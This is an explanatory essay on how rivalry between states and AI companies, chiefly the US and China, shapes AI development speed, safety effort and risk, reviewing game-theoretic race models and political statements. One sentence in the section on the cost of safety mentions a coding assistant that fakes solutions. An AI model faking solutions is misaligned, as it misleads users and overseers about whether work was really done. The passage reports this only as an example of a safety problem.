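# How competition between states shapes the range of AI development outcomes

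## What competition could change, and the terms needed to discuss it

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers also talk of two kinds of AI beyond today's frontier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that does most intellectual work as well as a person, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. No binding international rule limits how fast anyone may pursue either or sets how careful they must be. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described the United States and China as continuing to race while voicing concern about the risks.

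In this field, a race is a situation in which each developer speeds up because it fears a rival will arrive first. Fast progress alone is not a race, since a company might hurry only because customers will pay for a better product, and it would do so even without a rival. The dispute is over what the fear of coming second adds to other reasons for hurrying.

### Four features of a trajectory

A trajectory is a path of AI development over time. Competition can change four of its features: how fast capability grows, how much safety effort goes into each level of capability, who leads and by how much, and whether the rivals fight, deter one another or cooperate.

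The second feature includes the qualifier "each level of capability" because time alone does not produce safety. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argues for slowing down now, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Safety effort can also rise while speed stays the same. For example, the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, considers a rule under which American companies keep building at full pace but test each finished model for longer before releasing it.

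A lead is how far one developer or state is ahead of another, in capability or in months. In the fourth feature, fighting covers anything from sabotage of a data centre to open war, and deterrence means each side holds off because it expects retaliation. The features affect one another. For example, the third can determine the fourth, because a state that believes its rival is about to gain an overwhelming lead has a motive to strike early.

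### Width and odds

Nobody knows which trajectory AI will take, so the question concerns the range of outcomes that could still happen. Competition could change the width of that range, meaning which outcomes are possible, or the odds of each outcome within it. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2060. If rivalry rules out every date after 2040, the range narrows. If rivalry gives one state a reason to bomb another's data centres, the range gains a new outcome. If every outcome remains possible but the chance of a disastrous accident rises from one in fifty to one in ten, the odds worsen while the width stays the same.

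Writers differ on which of these they assert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a claim about width, that rivalry between states locks the world into a high-risk position and so removes the careful paths. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues mostly about odds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he writes that cutting corners is the default under competition but that vigorous action can still prevent catastrophe. He also adds outcomes to the range, including a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can step in. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, disputes which direction is dangerous. She thinks that a long, murky approach to AGI breeds miscalculation between states, and that a quick approach might be safer, but only if rivals can observe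 it.

The distinction matters for evidence because a single counterexample can refute the claim that competition has ruled something out. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, noted recent delays at its rival OpenAI too. Short delays by one company therefore seem to remain within the range. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the critical blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. The post does accept that something moved, since Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A six-week delay also shows little about whether a delay of years is possible. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making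 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Claims about odds are harder to test, because there is only one history to observe and the catastrophe has not happened.

### The competitors

The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, the charity 80,000 Hours divides Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and a few start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Chinese companies are inventive but much poorer. By the charity's figures, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power.

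How far China trails the United States in AI depends on what is measured. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and suggests adding two more because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap in early October at around 3 percent. In late November, Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index, 28 percent below the best American model's 65. New American releases and a change in the index's method explain some of that difference, but a lead is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Even a well-measured lead doesn't show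 what advantage it brings. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little beside it.

The follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States.

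The US and Chinese governments compete over AI as well as set rules for it. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, recounts how Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022, and how Beijing has responded with bans on exporting critical minerals. Governments also fund AI companies and buy their products. Brundage expects private companies to keep the technical lead with growing state support, including subsidies, help with security and faster construction of data centres, while armed forces and government agencies use more of their products.

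### Rivalry between firms and rivalry between states

A government can bind all the companies in its country at once, but no comparable authority exists above states. Amodei's plan for pacing, or deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up, reflects this difference. One company can act alone, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democracies can agree on shared standards and limits, though some forms of agreement raise legal problems and need government support. The last step, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, depends on each side's consent and a way to check compliance.

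Firms and states also compete for different things. Two firms can both grow richer as their products improve, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this in its model of competing developers. Relative strength matters more between states that fear domination, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure even if its own systems are as good as before.

Competition between states and competition between companies intensify each other. Foreign competition is the standard argument against binding domestic firms. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the American president rejects calls to slow down because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. Companies use the argument too. Amodei (2026), in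 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a full stop, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic's earlier essay, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, urges Washington to protect its advantage in computing power.

*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, published by Common Dreams, accuses executives and officials of using the Chinese threat as a pretext for an unpopular and unregulated AI build-out. Its evidence, which includes opinion polls and a summit that produced little on AI, shows that the argument is convenient for them but not that they disbelieve it. The accusation also does not fit Amodei neatly, since the essay in which he rejects a full stop asks Congress for mandatory testing and speed limits.

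The suspicion is mutual. Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run Global Times saw the American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). A few days after Amodei's second essay, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

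### Five terms

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so the same situation can have several, and some can be worse for everyone than others. Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing can be equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

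In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. For example, two shops on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. An owner who opens takes customers from a rival that stays shut and avoids losing customers to a rival that opens. If both open, they share the same weekly trade as before, and neither owner has a day off. Promising each other to stay shut does not help, because an owner who fully trusts the other's promise still does best by opening. To keep both shops shut, they need a rule that binds them both or a penalty for opening.

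A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, is a game in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and to race if the other races. Suppose two friends agree to carry a wardrobe upstairs. Each is glad to come if the other does, but would rather stay home than turn up alone. Reliable information about each other's plans is enough for them to cooperate. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether the United States and China are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, arguing that the benefits of winning are overestimated and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

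Whether two competitors are better off racing may depend on the size of the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 units, before counting the risk of loss, and two who always play safe earn 59. With no danger there is no dilemma, because both players do better by racing. But unsafe play builds up a chance of losing everything, and once that chance passes about 13 percent, the safe pair earns more on average, even though the unsafe move still earns more in each round.

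An externality is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the smoke neighbours breathe when someone heats their home with damp wood. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if developers also counted some of society's losses.

A hazard is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler with a constant hazard of 1 percent per month has about an 11 percent chance of failing within a year and a 45 percent chance within five years. Because risk accumulates in this way, a slower trajectory is safer only if the extra time lowers the hazard. Even stopping development would leave some hazard if existing systems were already too capable for the available means of control.

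### What safety costs in speed

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the basic worry that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Safety testing takes time, and The Business Times quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Safety work also takes people. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to safety and security, with more than 100 further employees to follow, according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Experiments on a model's behaviour also occupy chips that could train its successor. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder. It warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow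 our capability gains relative to competitors".

Sometimes there is no trade-off, because fixing a safety problem also improves the product. A coding assistant that fakes solutions is both a safety concern and a bad product, so fixing it earns money. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, that rival employers then took an interest in those practices, and that they sometimes had a similar effect on customers. He is describing his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. It works less well for externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside the transaction. Buyers pay for protection against failures that hurt them, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a stolen model or an engineered pandemic, whose victims are mostly other people. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI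 strategy, pointed to civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation go together. But an airline's safety failures endanger its own customers, and its competitors are bound by safety rules too.

Views on how competition affects AI development differ on four questions. The first is how much better it is to reach advanced AI first than second, if no catastrophe occurs. If the advantage is small, the fear behind the race is mistaken. The second is how competitors behave under pressure, since they may be tempted to cut safety without doing it. The third is whether agreement among scientists, or on ethical principles, can change what a developer does when a rival may not follow. The fourth is whether one party can check that another is keeping to a limit, because that determines how far a rival who would also slow down can rely on a promise to do so.

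## The view that competition drives safety down

Competition could make AI more dangerous even if every developer were careful and well informed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their safety effort because the others might. One company cuts testing to get ahead, its rivals do the same to keep up, and they all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same positions as before. This verbal account is plausible, but it doesn't show how far the cuts would go or what would stop them. Several game-theoretic models try to answer both questions.

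### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that hurts everyone, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

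A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity measures how much better it is to finish first than second when no disaster occurs, so a company that expects the winner to take the whole market has high enmity even if it bears its rivals no ill will.

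Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety that doesn't give the second team a reason to overtake, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

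With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4). If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

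The leader causes all this danger, although it never loses the lead. It cuts corners only because a close rival could otherwise overtake it by cutting more. It could be safer if its lead were longer or if winning brought a smaller advantage. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since it loses nothing by being slow. Competition therefore causes every disaster in the model, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knew how to build such a system safely at any speed, a team with no rivals could still cause a disaster.

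Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67 percent for two teams that know each other's capability, and 83 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

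### What rivals know about each other

The paper's most surprising claim is that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, its formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader skimps on safety if its rival is close behind, and two teams are more often close in capability than both weak.

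The claim that risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities does not always hold, even in the original model. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is about 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both are public. Armstrong and colleagues mention such exceptions in the body of the paper but omit them when they make the claim in the abstract.

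Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object to a more basic assumption, that the team with the best score always wins. Because research involves luck, a better score in their model only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, the first state wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 65 percent at 6, and 99 percent at 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model gives exactly the earlier formula, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

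In this model, information about rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals cut safety less when they learn that they are far apart, because the one behind sees that it could not catch up at any risk it would tolerate, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety more to get ahead. The second effect dominates only when the race is decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. In the plotted case, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it.

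Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with races from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead, revived a neglected satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, each side's capabilities were secret. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In these cases states hurried when the model predicts they would, but the cases don't show that hurrying made an accident more likely. They are also weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the four examples to illustrate it.

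Whether frontier AI is decisive in this sense is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Successive generations of language models look more like iteration, and the leading American companies are only months apart. If so, frontier AI falls in the dangerous region, where publicising how close the rivals are makes them less careful. A breakthrough that depended on a new idea would make frontier AI less decisive.

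Their model also covers cases in which the loser affects safety too, for instance because both sides deploy the technology. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's, because each side leaves some of the safety work to the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states, is more reassuring about the state that is behind. If hostility is moderate, or that state is not very capable, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

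### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, find that a race to AGI might continue even when it is very dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. If more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose more than it gains.

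As an invented example, suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe would cost every company 150, and the chance of catastrophe is one half whoever builds it. The expected gain from building AGI is 50 and the expected loss is 75, so a company with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build AGI regardless, the company faces the expected loss of 75 whether or not it races, and winning would bring it the expected gain of 50. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda likewise explains that firms race because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would harm them even if they stayed out.

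This would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry. It doesn't show that they are sincere, since a company that wanted to keep out new competitors would ask for rules too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also argues that greater danger does not stop a race. It cites work by Growiec and Prettner on impatience, in which people give less weight to the future as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing that risk. Other models contradict the paper's conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a high enough risk rules out racing.

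The remedies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model depend on how many firms are competing. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting access to computing power in that case could make AGI less safe. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect. Dziuda also suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That could work for companies but not for rival great powers.

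### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure with a model of a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI company, or lab, chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early.

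Gan compares labs that race with labs under a common rule, which holds every lab to the single research share that would maximize their combined profits.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
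| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The difference comes from how much the hazard must fall before a lab accepts another month of delay. Under a common rule the labs arrive together and one of them still gets the prize, so they lose only by waiting. Gan sets that loss at 0.25 percent a month, so the labs accept any month of delay that lowers the total accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab deciding alone ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two, so it requires a reduction three times as large. Delay also lowers its odds of winning the prize, which raises the required reduction much further. Altogether, it refuses any month of delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 0.083, which is 33 times the threshold the labs would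 set together.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments, not measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set the reward for arriving early at the level that would make them choose that share. The 69 months and 6 percent are the model's results from these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

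The common rule's research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and the labs get through takeoff only because their computing power doubles every six months in the model. When Gan limits the delay to a year, the best rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. That limit matters because the model leaves out foreign rivals, and an American rule that added four years to takeoff would be hard to keep if Chinese developers remained less than a year behind.

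The share of the danger that comes from the prize itself is less certain than the table implies. If Gan removes only the reward for arriving early, 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule closes. If labs already count all the harm their research does, removing the reward closes only 39 percent. The prize and the ignored harm multiply each other's effects, because a lab that ignores most of the harm finds any prize more tempting. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average of the two figures falls from 65 to 44 percent, and the ignored harm becomes the larger cause.

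Gan cannot fit the model if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. In either case, no level of reward for arriving early makes racing labs settle on spending half their computing power on capability. Both conditions are plausible. Median forecasts from the AI Futures Project put the takeoff period at 9 to 18 months, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, though these should be lower than Gan's figure because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The labs still hurry under these conditions. Delay improves safety less when takeoff is short, because it prolongs the world's exposure to systems that are already dangerous. If the risk is low, ordinary impatience is enough to make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability, so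 the reward for arriving early no longer explains their haste.

The benefit of slowing down also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. Gan finds that if they learned nothing over time, even labs under a common rule would develop AI at full speed.

### One lab's restraint, and voluntary audits

One lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If it drops to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its two rivals drop only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. But Gan finds that a small step by one lab can make its rivals speed up if the prize is small enough relative to everything else they stand to lose.

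Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase a danger that it fully shared. Armstrong and colleagues warn about a different kind of openness, in which rivals know each other's capabilities but keep their methods secret. Gan treats immediate publication by every lab as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

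In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from hurrying. The audits could still make labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. The labs would undo part of the benefit by racing harder, raising research from 50 to 75 percent.

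At that point research and safety use all the computing power and customers get none, which no real company could sustain. This happens in the model because the labs earn nothing from serving customers, so Gan probably overstates how much of the audits' benefit the labs would undo. Even with that offset, the audits cut the risk by 21 points, slightly more than one lab's near-halt does. But the calculation assumes that every lab makes the change, which a voluntary accord cannot ensure, and it does not test how well the audits would work.

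### When rules only slow useful work

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to study when unsafe conduct would spread through an industry. Developers in their model tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best move. Two developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win a prize. A developer that skips precautions works s times as fast, but has a probability p of losing everything it has earned.

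If the prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way, the risk p has two important thresholds. Two careful developers finish together and split the prize. Two careless developers earn their halves s times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − p, so both do better by being careless when s(1 − p) is more than 1. If skipping precautions makes work 50 percent faster, this holds for any risk below 33 percent. Imitation, however, favours careful conduct only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent in this example. This threshold is much higher because a careful developer who meets a careless one loses the whole prize.

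When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, regulation helps because developers become careless even though they would all be better off being careful. Above 78 percent, they are careful without rules, and below 33 percent, rules only slow useful work. As the number of competitors grows beyond two, the range in which developers need regulation extends upwards until no level of risk is high enough to keep them careful without rules, because a larger group is more likely to include one careless developer who wins.

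If the prize is far off, ordinary income matters more and careful conduct spreads by itself. If accidents are also unlikely, developers may be more cautious than is good for them, and close monitoring can hold back work that would have benefited everyone. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating before anyone knows how near the prize is and how large the risk is.

However, their thresholds should not guide policy on catastrophic risk. A 33 percent chance of disaster is tolerable in the model because a disaster costs a developer no more than its earnings. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for a short race when the competitors share the damage, but this version still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. That is reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but if it would kill members of the public, rules would start to help at a much lower level of risk.

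In the original model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, studied races in which a few developers have many connections and most have only a few. They found that unsafe conduct becomes much rarer and there is less need for regulation. They suggest that a regulator could concentrate on the few developers that influence the rest. But their simulations involve a hundred or more developers, while at the frontier of AI a handful of companies all compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original model.

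### A fixed trade-off and a single prize

The main objection to these models is that they assume what they set out to show. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from a team's score, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have speed and safety draw on the same resources, and Han and colleagues make careless work faster by definition. *Against racing to AGI* likewise assumes that racers sacrifice some safety for an advantage. In practice, careless work can cause setbacks. Han and colleagues concede that their model leaves out the possibility that unsafe conduct lengthens the race, for instance by damaging the public's trust in developers.

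A good reply to this objection is that the models concern unprofitable safety work, such as another month of testing on a finished product, and competition puts that work at risk however much other safety work is profitable. The objection still matters for the size of the effect, and it can change the advice. In a 2021 model by Stafford and others, described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety and research progress complement each other, and a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a larger gap always lowers it. When enmity is high, a government deciding whether to lengthen its lead would therefore get opposite answers from the two models.

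The assumption of a single prize has a larger effect on the results. In Han and colleagues' formula, if skipping precautions makes work only 1 percent faster, carelessness still spreads at any risk below 67 percent, because whoever finishes first wins everything. But in real AI competition so far, companies have overtaken one another and customers have switched, so the first company to reach one milestone may be second at the next. Han and colleagues model one race, but they acknowledge that AGI may require several on different timescales.

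In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, lower enmity can represent a smaller prize, since enmity measures the winner's advantage. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety once enmity is 0.2 or less. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what the labs have at stake cuts their research from 50 to about 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. The remaining risk is still about eight times the risk under the common rule, because labs still gain from a head start even when the prize is smaller.

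## The view that one state should stay ahead, and the reply that there is no finish line

Many supporters of American leadership accept that a close race would be dangerous, and conclude that the United States should make sure the race isn't close. They argue that whoever leads in AI sets the terms for everyone else, and that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. They also argue that a country that stops alone hands its lead to a rival, who would be less careful or would misuse what it built.

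### The American case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for staying ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", which authoritarian governments could use to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. He thought China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously, unless American laboratories became much harder to steal from. If neither side was ahead when AI began to improve itself, he expected both to abandon caution. He argued that a lead of two years, but not two months, would let the democracies stop for six months over a safety problem and still be ahead. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, noted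 that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

The US government's version of this view emphasizes power more than safety. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares winning this race to winning the space race. But the space race had a clear finish, and the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing it.

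On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures but called losing the American edge a threat to national security. Two weeks later, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also claimed there that America leads the world in "superintelligence", a word his administration uses for AI in general, not specifically for systems smarter than people.

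Aschenbrenner and Trump both want a lead, but Aschenbrenner would give up part of it for safety if necessary, while Trump wants to keep all of it. Every month the leader spends on extra testing gives its rival a month to catch up, so the leader cannot use that month both for safety and to preserve its lead. A government could build up its lead now and use it for safety later, when the systems are more dangerous. But if it will not slow down today because a rival is close behind, the same reason may well apply then.

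Sarah Kreps favours speed for another reason. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles, but developers keep their progress in AI inside code, data and private computer clusters. She therefore expects the period before AGI to be the most dangerous, and she thinks AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She suggests that AGI itself might calm a crisis by forecasting for both sides how a blockade or sanctions would turn out.

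Kreps's argument supports fast development but not a secretive lead, because it assumes that each government can follow the other's progress, for instance through published test results and the tracking of computing power. Trump rejected that kind of openness after his September summit with Xi Jinping. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Her argument is also weaker if AGI is close, because there would then be no long period of uncertainty to shorten. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

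### What the Chinese government says it wants

The Chinese government describes its aims as development, wide use and a larger say in the rules. Leadership is an official aim in Beijing too, since a 2017 national plan set the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he offered to help developing countries build their own AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

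These offers also serve Chinese interests. Countries that build their services on free Chinese models will tend to adopt Chinese technical standards and buy compatible products. The American plan predicts that the largest ecosystem will bring this same influence. A country can gain it without having the best model, because a slightly weaker model that anyone can download may set more standards than a stronger one that is expensive or restricted.

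Xi's language is more cooperative than Trump's, but neither leader has offered to develop AI more slowly. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. After the Shenzhen summit, China's official account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

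### How long the American lead is

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. He did not say what he was comparing, and most estimates that specify a comparison give a shorter lead.

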